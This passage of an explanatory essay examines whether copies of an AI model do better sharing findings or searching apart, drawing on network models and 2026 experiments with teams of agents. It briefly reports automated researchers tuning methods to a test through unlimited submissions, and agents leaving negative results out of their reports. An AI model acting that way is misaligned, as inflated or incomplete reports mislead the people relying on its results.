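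| 100 | 0.5 | 1.77 | about 16 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.79 | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.29 | about 56 |

At a correlation of 0.5, using ten times as many copies is equivalent to making only three or four times as many independent attempts. The correlation varies by task, so an operator has to measure it. The calculation applies only when the copies work on the same problem and only one answer counts, so there is no such loss when a thousand copies each answer a different customer.

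### The case for instant sharing

People who expect AI systems to take over much of today's office and research work often count instant sharing of knowledge among the systems' greatest advantages. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls human education slow and painful. He contrasts it with digital models, where thousands of identical copies can each study different data and combine what they learn by averaging.

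The averaging happens during training. Each copy computes how its own data should change the weights, and every copy then receives the average change. The copies stay identical, but each has learned from all the data. In Lazer and Friedman's model, an agent that imitates a neighbour gives up its own solution, which may have been promising. Averaging pools the copies' evidence without this loss, so identical copies can keep learning as long as their data differ.

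Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, add that an operator can duplicate a system's memory as well as its weights. They find it plausible that the culture of very advanced AI systems would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, which has to pass through speech and writing and loses detail on the way. But they caution that a record of what another agent did and saw may not be enough to learn how to make decisions. They treat large groups of similar instances that constantly share knowledge as only one possibility. Another is a varied population of specialists that organizes itself through something like a market.

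In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. A central AI learns from everything its copies see, from customer conversations to engineering decisions, and keeps making new copies of itself. Ideas spread through the firm instantly and without loss. Patel is only 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

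Patel's central AI closely resembles March's organizational code. It learns quickly from its copies (a high p2), and each new copy starts with its beliefs (a p1 of 1). In March's model, such a firm would stop learning early. But the members in that model never observe reality, whereas Patel's copies deal with customers and products every day. New evidence could therefore keep correcting the central AI's beliefs, if the copies keep trying things whose results could prove it wrong.

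*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a Situational Awareness essay on automating AI research, suggests that the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated researchers could run at once. They could learn from one another's work in parallel and read about every experiment their laboratory had ever run. The laboratory would need to train only one and could then copy it. If all of them worked on one problem where only the best answer counted, and their results had a correlation of 0.5, they would do about as well as 20,000 independent researchers, which is far fewer than 100 million but still a very large research group.

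Lazer and Friedman's agents have no memory of failed experiments, so it is easy to underestimate the benefit of avoiding repeated failures. An agent on a local optimum keeps flipping random digits, including ones it has already tried, and needs 72 flips on average to test all twenty changes. Nine isolated agents would need about 650 flips in total for each of them to rule out the same twenty changes. If they shared a record of the changes they had tried, and each agent tried only changes not yet on it, the group would need 20 flips. *Learning to Share* (2026) gives an example of the same kind of waste in real systems, in which several isolated teams of AI agents each extract the same fact from a web page or write equivalent intermediate code without seeing the other teams' work.

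Sharing also spreads successes immediately, which matters most when time is short. In the bakery example with nine copies that start from 010, the sharing copies have an average score of about 0.60 after two rounds, and the isolated copies 0.58. After three rounds, the isolated copies are ahead, with 0.63 against 0.60. An operator who can run only two rounds and needs every copy to perform well should let them share. If she needs just one good answer, she should keep them apart even with only two rounds, because by then there is a 90% chance that at least one isolated copy has found the best solution.

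### When experiments cost money

The models limit the number of rounds but include no cost per trial. For an AI group, a trial may mean running a calculation for a fraction of a cent or training a new model on thousands of processors. The cost of a trial affects how many separate searches are worthwhile.

Suppose one complete search, from a starting point to a local optimum, takes 100 experiments. It always produces an acceptable answer and has a 20% chance of producing the best one, which is worth an extra $10,000. If the searches are independent, a second search raises the chance of finding the best answer from 20% to 36%, so it is worth $1,600 on average. Each further search adds less. The operator should keep adding searches as long as the next one is worth more than its 100 experiments cost.

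| Cost per experiment | Separate searches worth paying for | Chance of finding the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 14 | 96% |
| $5 | 7 | 79% |
| $10 | 4 | 59% |
| $20 | 1 | 20% |

A group that shares instantly and always adopts the best result carries out only one search, however many copies it has. When an experiment costs $1, the group gives up most of its chance of finding the best answer. When an experiment costs $20, sharing has no such drawback, because a second search would cost more than it gained. The copies also finish the single search sooner by dividing the work. If the copies tend to end up in the same place even when they work apart, additional searches are worth less than in the table, which also favours sharing.

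Situational Awareness says that limited computing power for experiments is probably the main bottleneck for automated AI research, and that it could leave millions of researchers waiting for their jobs to finish. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with the essay's estimate that most projects could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of their computing power by avoiding trivial bugs and running only informative experiments. A shared record of past results should help copies choose those experiments. According to the essay, however, researchers usually test ideas on a small scale and extrapolate, and many important discoveries needed little computing power. The same project could therefore have reason to keep its copies apart during small early tests and bring them together before a large final one.

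Copies that share their results still duplicate some experiments if they all choose at the same moment, because none of them can see what the others are about to try. On the landscape with twenty digits, about 18% of experiments duplicate another copy's when there are nine copies, and 80% do when there are 100. To avoid this, copies have to share their plans as well as their results.

### Seeing a result and adopting it

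All the predictions of harm assume that copies act on the best result they see. But a copy can read about a better solution and continue with its own, so a fully informed copy can do anything an isolated one could. If one operator chooses the rules for all copies, the best plan for a fully informed group can't do worse than the best plan for a group of isolated copies, apart from the resources spent on reading. The harm in these models therefore comes from how agents respond to information, and a sparse network is one way to limit the harm from a bad response rule.

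The nine copies that start from 010 illustrate this. Suppose the operator tells three of them to begin by opening early, three by selling coffee and three by giving up baking on site. She also tells each copy to keep improving its own version until no single change helps, whatever the others report. All nine can read every score throughout. Six copies reach 111, and the three stuck at 000 can then adopt it. The group always finds the best solution and can stop searching as soon as one copy reaches it, whereas isolated copies would each have to finish their own search.

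This reasoning also applies to noisy evidence. If some copies have instructions to keep testing an option that looks worse, the whole group can use all the data. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer this remedy for scientists.

A single operator also removes the free-rider problem among slow learners in March's model, because she owns all the copies and so bears both the losses and the gains from slow learning. She can tell half of them to adopt the group's view at once and the other half to wait ten rounds, and the copies that wait don't miss out on promotions. Patel likewise expects workers in a fully automated firm not to pursue aims that conflict with the firm's. Slow learning still helps only if the copies that learn slowly hold different beliefs to begin with.

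Seeing others' work might even increase diversity. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company SSI, suggested in an interview with Patel that an agent that can inspect what everyone else is doing may decide that an approach is already taken and look for another. He described this as a natural response to competition and did not cite an experiment. In Lazer and Friedman's model, information about others can only make an agent more like them, so the model can't represent agents that avoid approaches others have taken.

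### What a division of search requires

A plan of this kind works only if the copies follow it. A simulated agent can ignore a number completely, but a language model's next words depend on everything in its context. A copy that has just read about a solution with a score of 0.60 may drift towards it, even if its instructions tell it to keep working on one that scores 0.40. The operator could keep the better solution out of the copy's context until later. That would probably work, but it amounts to using a sparse network or intermittent contact, and it loses information in the same way. She could also share only the failures, which would save repeated work without giving the copies a high-scoring solution to imitate.

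Copies can also fail to divide the work even when each tries to be different. If nine copies read the same list of approaches at the same time and reason the same way, they may all choose the same new one. They need something that distinguishes them. Random choice helps, but nine copies that each pick one of twenty digits at random still test only 7.4 different digits on average. If each copy has a different number from one to nine and tests the digit with that number, they test nine different digits. Copies can also avoid duplicates by choosing in turn and announcing their choices.

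Operators can also give copies different starting directions so that they don't all pursue nearly identical ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes doing this with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could exchange findings through a shared forum. Each copy got a slightly different and deliberately ambiguous prompt. Ambiguous prompts leave room for ideas that the operator hasn't had, while precise ones make it easier to check that the copies are doing different things.

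The starting points must also lead to different local optima, and starting points that look different may not. In the bakery landscape, the solutions 001, 010 and 100 each contain a different single activity, and any two of them differ in two of their three digits, but the steepest step from each leads to 000. Three copies that started at these solutions would seem to be pursuing separate strategies but would all end at the same local optimum. A fourth copy that started at 011 would reach a different answer, 111. The number of different answers the copies reach when they work alone is therefore a better measure of their diversity than how different their first attempts are.

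One model may have trouble producing such starting points. Sutskever told Patel that language models resemble one another because they learn from much the same data in the first stage of training, and that differences begin to appear in later stages. Copies of a single model share all these stages. Sutskever also doubted that copies of himself would add much, because a research group needs people who think differently. Patel thought that just making the sampling more random would produce gibberish. If they are right, an operator may need different models, training or source material to get starting points that short instructions can't provide.

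### Predictions to test

The models and calculations lead to the following predictions about groups of AI agents:

1. Copies that start with the same context, share instantly and are free to switch will soon hold fewer different solutions than copies that work apart. Repeated runs of the sharing group will also end at the same answer more often.
2. If identical copies only discuss a question and can't test their answers, the speed at which they adopt the group's view will make no difference to its accuracy. A majority vote will approach the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.
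3. Extra copies will soon stop improving a sharing group's result, once the group tests most of the changes that the model tends to propose. On problems with several local optima, isolated copies whose best answer the operator selects will benefit from larger numbers for longer.
4. On problems where any series of improvements leads to the best answer, sharing groups will get there sooner and no group will end with a better answer.
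5. On problems with several local optima, sharing groups will be ahead at short deadlines and isolated groups at long ones. The more an experiment costs, the larger the budget at which isolation begins to pay.
6. Copies that see everything but keep to assigned directions until they can make no further progress will do at least as well as isolated copies with the same directions. If they do worse, or converge as quickly as copies that are free to switch, then seeing a result is itself enough to change what a copy does.
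7. Starting directions will improve a group's final answer only if they increase the number of different answers that copies reach on their own. Directions that change only the wording or the first draft will have no effect.
8. When only the best answer counts, a group made up of several equally capable models will gain more from each additional attempt than the same number of copies of one model, by an amount that depends on how much less their results are correlated.

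## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers connected other learning programs in communication networks before they connected copies of a language model. In 2022, Nisioti and colleagues built networks of reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and let neighbours share their experience. In 2024, they studied groups of language models. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, groups whose connections changed over time did better than fully connected ones. The agents also copied each other imperfectly and with a delay, which kept them exploring for longer but could distort what they passed on.

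In many other studies, language models discussed questions without being able to test their answers. Hemmatian and colleagues report that moderately sparse networks did best in this work, because errors in dense networks reached every agent. An agent sometimes dropped a correct answer to match the majority, and instructing it to defend its own position could make this worse. In one study, agents that showed no bias individually developed a strong shared bias as a group. A vote among copies would not produce such a bias, because it only adds up answers the copies reached separately. Agents that discuss a question can therefore do worse than the vote calculated for copies that differ only by chance.

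Several experiments from 2026 gave agents problems where they could test their ideas. These experiments are more directly relevant to the predictions about copies that search and share.

### Sixteen copies on the oil-search map

He et al. gave the game that Mason and Watts had designed for people to 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. As in the original game, each copy had three neighbours and played 15 rounds. The grid was 101 by 101 points. The prompt described the network and asked each copy to maximize its own total payoff.

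He and his colleagues made 60 landscapes, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty, and used each one on all eight of Mason and Watts's networks. This gave 480 games for each type of agent. Every landscape had a single highest point worth 100, and the hardest ones also had eight lower peaks.

Of the copies' 7,680 first choices, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid, so a group of 16 usually learned the payoff of only one point in the first round. On the hardest landscapes, about 5% of points had a payoff of 80 or more, so 16 random points would have a 56% chance of including at least one, compared with 5% for a single point. Average path length made no significant difference to these groups, partly because the copies had no different results to share at first.

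He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first-round prompt to ask each copy to choose its first point at random. This change raised the average payoff by 9.44 points per round. By comparison, payoffs differed by less than 3 points between the most and least efficient networks for every type of simulated agent.

The table also includes two Bayesian agents, which are conventional programs that estimate the payoff at every point from the results so far. They favour points with a high estimate or high uncertainty. Ranges in the first two rows cover the three levels of difficulty.

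| | Copies, default prompt | Copies, random first choice | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff in the last round | 84–91 | 93–97 | 97–100 |
| Games in which someone found a payoff of at least 99 | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% |
| Change in payoff per extra step of average path length | −0.41 (not significant) | −1.37 (p = 0.003) | −0.99 and −1.26 |
| Choices close to a neighbour's previous choice | 77% | 86% | 74–75% |
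| Correlation between an agent's copying and its payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87–0.90 |

The large effect of the added sentence supports the prediction that copies gain much less from sharing when they start alike. But the results do not support Lazer and Friedman's claim that slow networks do better on difficult problems. Once the copies started in different places, shorter paths helped, as they had among people, and the effect of path length did not differ significantly between easy and hard landscapes. Like the human players, the copies did not get stuck when they agreed early, because they could move to any point. In the last round, path length no longer significantly affected any simulated agent.

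Both kinds of copies imitated their neighbours more than people did (54%), and their imitation was less closely correlated with success than people's was (0.69). He and colleagues suggest that the copies moved towards their neighbours without enough regard for how well those neighbours had done. The correlation can't prove this, because an agent that stays at a peak next to a neighbour also counts as copying. The Bayesian agents ended as close together as the copies, at an average distance of two or three units, but usually on a better point, so the copies' main problem was the point they converged on rather than convergence itself.

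These results come from one model with one prompt template, on a simple map over only 15 rounds. Every copy had three neighbours in every game, so the experiment measures how much the speed of sharing matters but can't show whether the copies would have done better without sharing.

It is also unclear why the copies chose the centre. They may not have considered where the others would start, but He and colleagues note that a preference for the middle of the grid would have the same effect.

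Copies of a model can also start alike in tasks with no obvious middle. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes runs of one model, Qwen3-8B, that searched for information without communicating. In one example, four runs opened with nearly the same query, retrieved the same wrong number from the wrong paper, and never found the right record. Each later query depended on what the earlier ones had returned, so runs that began alike tended to stay alike. Isolation may therefore not create enough differences between copies, even though it preserves the ones they already have.

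### Nine automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether different starting directions could keep copies of a model from pursuing the same ideas. In this project, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 shared a forum and worked on an open research problem, training a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. Each copy proposed methods and trained models in its own workspace. It could also exchange code with the others and send its results to a server for a score.

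The score, called performance gap recovered, is

(s − w)/(c − w)

where w is the performance of the weak model, c is that of the strong model when it trains on correct answers, and s is the result of the method under test. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model could reach 80%, and a new method reaches 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23.

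In the directed team, one copy was given a vague starting direction to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another was told to give some training examples more weight than others. After five days, or 800 hours of work in total across the nine copies, this team had recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. A second team of nine had no separate directions. According to Anthropic, its members quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best score was almost triple the human one, so somewhat below 0.69.

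To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of method, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of copies working in family i. If all nine copies work in the same family, the entropy is 0 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work in a different family, it is 1.45 bits, and if all nine work in different families, it is 3.17 bits. Entropy soon collapsed in the team without directions, which concentrated on a few families such as self-training. The directed team avoided this.

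The experiment does not show that sharing caused the collapse, because both teams could read the same kind of forum. Nine isolated copies without directions might also have chosen self-training, just as the separate search runs began with the same query. To test whether sharing contributed, an experimenter would also need isolated teams with and without directions.

Wen and colleagues also ran only one team of nine in each condition, so chance may explain part of the difference. They calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling the copies within a team. But these copies influenced one another, so the intervals don't measure how much a second team would have differed from the first. The directions may also have contained useful hints, so a team could have improved because the advice was good, not only because it differed between members.

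The final score may also overstate how well the methods work, because the copies could submit as many results as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test. When Wen and colleagues applied the best method to new tasks, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. In a trial with a much larger model and Anthropic's own training system, a method from the project produced no significant improvement.

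### How the copies found each other's results

During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways for copies to read each other's findings. The first was a keyword search of a database, and the second was a more flexible search tool. The third, which worked best, placed all findings in each copy's workspace, where it could browse them like its own files. Even with the flexible tool, the copies mostly wrote keyword-like queries, so they missed relevant findings they didn't know to look for.

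In Lazer and Friedman's model, all three systems put every copy one step from every other, but the copies learned more in some systems than in others. The connections in a group of AI agents are therefore a poor measure of how efficiently the group shares findings. The result also means that better access to others' findings can help research, provided the copies have separate directions, as they did in the main experiment.

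Vague directions worked better than detailed ideas. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, many of them again involved self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Some ideas sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and copies that had to pursue them wasted time. These observations come from development runs, not full-scale tests, but they suggest that a model may be bad at coming up with different directions for its own copies.

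Wen and colleagues also compared their approach with evolutionary search. Evolutionary search can maintain many kinds of idea, but because it selects them only by score, it may discard a good one after a technical failure. A copy that reads the training log can find the fault, fix it and try again. In simulations of bandit problems, the only way to correct an underestimate caused by an unlucky result is to run more trials, whereas a researcher who understands why a trial failed may need far fewer.

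### Human ideas as starting directions

In a related study four months later, different starting directions had little benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct faults in small models. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The copies shared a survey of earlier research, a forum with their code and a leaderboard.

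One experiment dealt with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team seven times each. Some teams received no human idea, some received one idea for all five copies, and others received a different human idea for each copy. All three kinds scored similarly, with the unguided teams slightly ahead.

Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of proposals across eight families of method, using a window of eleven successive proposals. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, which is early in a run, since they recorded 152 proposals in the main experiment on jailbreaks. In the second half of the runs, all teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of eleven proposals belong to the same family.

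The rapid loss of variety fits the prediction for copies that can see each other's results and switch approaches freely. Each copy first had to implement the human idea and try to improve it, but could then abandon it if another approach clearly worked better. The result also fits the prediction that starting directions improve the final answer only if they lead to different final answers, though Chen and colleagues did not measure what each copy would have found alone.

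Several differences could explain why directions helped in April but not in August. The April team received vague directions, whereas the August teams received detailed ideas. The August copies also used a newer model and all read the same survey of earlier research. Chen and colleagues think the dominant literature led the copies to the same methods. In their main runs on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% of proposals used the same basic approach.

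The jailbreak problem may also have had fewer dead ends. On this problem and one other, the copies switched training methods when a second one scored higher, so agreeing on the first had not trapped them. Across all ten faults in the study, teams that explored more widely did not score higher. If most paths lead to a good method, a team loses little by following one and abandoning the rest.

Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety by having another model reject proposals it considered too predictable. This scored better than the usual system on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. In a separate behavioural test, the less obvious method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. There was only one run per fault, so these results show that less obvious methods can work, but not how often.

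In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of sharing by removing the forum from a team working on sycophancy. The team's score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, which suggests that sharing helped, but each condition had only one run. The complete system scored 29.4% in a separate comparison that tested the literature survey. Its two scores therefore differ by about as much as the forum's apparent effect.

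### Teams that share and copies that work alone

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of communicating agents with the same number of agents working independently. Each agent had the same model, tools and resources in both conditions. Team members had no assigned roles and communicated by recording findings, failures and scores in shared files.

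Park and colleagues' main task was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. Newer models solve most of these games, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which left room for improvement. They counted a game as solved if any copy of the model completed all its levels. They also tested teams on two longer problems. In one, the copies wrote a program to pack irregular shapes into a small rectangle. In the other, the copies made the smallest program they could that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy.

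| Task | Model | Copies in the team | Best independent result | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid games, share solved | Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| Grid games, share solved | Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing, score from 0 to 1 | Opus 4.6 | 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit recognition, size (smaller is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

The teams did more than combine several chances of success. In one game, six of 64 independent attempts succeeded. If three attempts are picked at random from these 64, the chance that at least one is a success is

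1 − C(58, 3)/C(64, 3) = 25.9%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Teams of three solved the game in 90% of trials. In another game, all 64 independent attempts failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. These large gains were concentrated in a few games, and most of the 25 remained unsolved in either condition.

Park and colleagues' results reverse the predicted effect of time. In the models, groups that share information lead at short deadlines, and isolated groups catch up later on problems with local optima. In the experiments, the independent copies led until each copy had produced about 400,000 tokens (fragments of text). The teams first had to spend effort on coordination, but with more time they overtook the independent copies. They also did better on the packing problem, where changes to a good arrangement can easily lead to a dead end.

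This is partly because progress in the grid games accumulates. Once one copy works out how to complete a level, the others can use that knowledge on the next. They can benefit without giving up a promising answer, unlike an agent that copies a whole solution in Lazer and Friedman's model.

The team's rules also protected diversity. Each copy had to announce an approach different from those already taken. It could adopt another copy's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and still had to keep one meaningful variation of its own. On the longer problems, copies combined improvements and reused ideas from one another's failed attempts, much as partial copying creates new solutions in simulations.

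The experiment supports the prediction that copies can see all of each other's work without harm if they keep to different approaches. It doesn't test what happens when copies are free to adopt the best answer immediately. It also doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing. Some of the teams' advantage may come from the rule that kept their approaches different, since the independent copies had no comparable rule.

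At these sizes, the results do not support the prediction that extra copies soon stop helping a sharing group. It took 13 independent copies to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. Park and colleagues note that returns may diminish beyond five. Extra copies could still stop helping in larger teams, once the teams have tried most of the ideas the model tends to propose.

Communication also costs more money, because the teams produced nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent copies. But matching the teams' results with independent copies would have taken 3.8 times as many tokens as the team of three used, and 4.9 times as many as the team of five. In these games, communication would help an operator who can afford a long search, but not one with a very small budget.

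### When communication adds little

Park and colleagues found no such advantage on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out with computer commands. Two communicating copies did better than one copy, but no better than the best of two independent copies. The agents may not have been able to rank unfinished solutions reliably with the available feedback. This explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which copies gained much more from a reliable test than from a vote.

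Five agents searching for scientific laws also gained little from sharing in *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026). Neither a fully connected group nor a star, in which agents communicate through a central member, clearly did better than independent agents, and a ring did worse. This ranking is the reverse of the one in Lazer and Friedman's model, but the ring may also have differed in when its agents updated their work. *The Weight of Teamwork* recommends testing timing and network shape separately, including evaluations of the proposed laws in messages, and repeating runs.

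Agents also have to report what they learn. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) estimated how much communication groups from four model families need to eliminate wrong hypotheses. When agents decided what to report, they often left out results, especially negative ones that could have ruled out a hypothesis. Groups whose agents reported less needed a larger increase in communication to compensate. A shared record of failures could save a group many repeated experiments, but only if the agents keep it complete.

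More capable agents can also gain less from communication. In the same study, more reasoning effort made individual agents at least as likely to solve the problem, but it led them to choose the same most informative paths, so the group explored fewer paths and benefited less from sharing. Each agent's choice was sensible individually, but the group needed some members to choose differently, as on the small invented landscape where nine copies that shared every result did worse than one. More random sampling made the agents choose from a wider range of options and gain more from communication.

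Communication can widen a search if agents ask for help only when they need it. *Ask on Demand* (2026) tested this by measuring both the differences between agents' paths and coverage, the total range that the group explored. Coverage can be higher even when paths are more similar. If three agents each look at four products that nobody else looks at, they cover twelve products. If each looks at ten, five that all three look at and five that nobody else does, they cover twenty.

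On one set of tasks, agents that could ask for help followed more varied paths than independent agents, with about the same coverage. On a shopping task, their paths were slightly more alike than those of independent agents, but they covered more products. They performed better in both cases. These results suggest that information about others' work may help an agent avoid repeating it. The shopping result also shows that a fall in diversity does not always mean a group has stopped exploring.

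The effect of communication may also depend on the agents' instructions. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had groups write research proposals on 20 topics, telling some agents to act as senior researchers and others as first-year doctoral students. It measured how much the proposals differed in meaning and found that the effect of the communication structure varied between these roles. Results from tests with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to groups with different instructions, even if they use the same model.

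### Early commitment to one peer

A team can settle too early on whom to consult, as well as on an answer. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model two simulated peers that answered arithmetic questions, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In each of 50 rounds, the model saw both peers' records and chose which peer would answer the next question. The prompt included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve more testing.

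Choi and colleagues ran this test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. All three models tended to choose one peer almost every time, and in many runs that was the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others when Choi and colleagues varied the peers' success rates, but it still often committed to one peer too early.

Zollman's doctors abandon a good treatment in a similar way. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and then always picks the one with the higher success rate. There is a 20% chance that the better peer fails and the worse one succeeds (0.4 × 0.5). The worse peer's success rate then stays above 0% however often it fails later, so the agent never returns to the better one.

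A standard remedy, called the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. The agent chooses the peer with the highest value of

average success + √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the agent has chosen that peer. After 11 rounds, a peer with six successes in ten attempts scores 1.09. A peer that failed its only attempt scores 1.55, so the agent tries it again. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

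Choi and colleagues tested this remedy with Qwen2.5-7B and peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. They counted how often the model still chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds:

| Help given to the model | Runs that ended mostly with the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Records and a reminder to explore | 50.0% |
| The formula as well | 23.3% |
| Scores calculated by a separate program | 0% |

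Picking a peer at random at the start and never switching would also result in choosing the worse peer half the time. The model used the scores well once it had them but often failed to apply the formula. Telling smaller models to keep exploring may therefore not be enough, and an operator may need a program that assigns some of the trials.

This experiment does not measure whether a whole team converges, since only one model makes decisions. The newest model in the two-peer test, GPT-5, is from 2025, so current models may explore better. But the experiment shows that exact records and a reminder to explore do not guarantee enough exploration, even with only two options.

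### Teams that mix models

Early commitment can also waste the variety in a team of different models. Choi and colleagues teamed GPT-5 with three smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer difficult science questions. In each round, an agent chose a peer, read its answer and revised its own. Guided only by a prompt to balance exploration and exploitation, GPT-5 chose the Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions, so it learned almost nothing about the other two.

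A separate program that rewarded agents for trying less familiar peers spread the choices more evenly and improved the team's answers. It also helped ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B that each had a different passage, only some of which contained the facts needed to answer a question. When these copies chose their peers from a prompt alone, they did worse than with random choices. Identical models can thus have different useful information, but they may fail to find it in one another.

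The mixed-team experiment does not test the prediction that several equally capable models gain more from extra attempts than copies of one model, because GPT-5 was much stronger than the other three models. A strong model may gain little from weaker ones even if they make different mistakes. In related work, Hemmatian and colleagues report that groups of agents with more varied values performed better up to a point, but very large differences made the groups unstable. A direct test would compare a team of different models of similar ability with equally large teams of copies of each model. It would also need to measure how correlated the models' results are, because different models trained on much the same data may still fail on the same problems.
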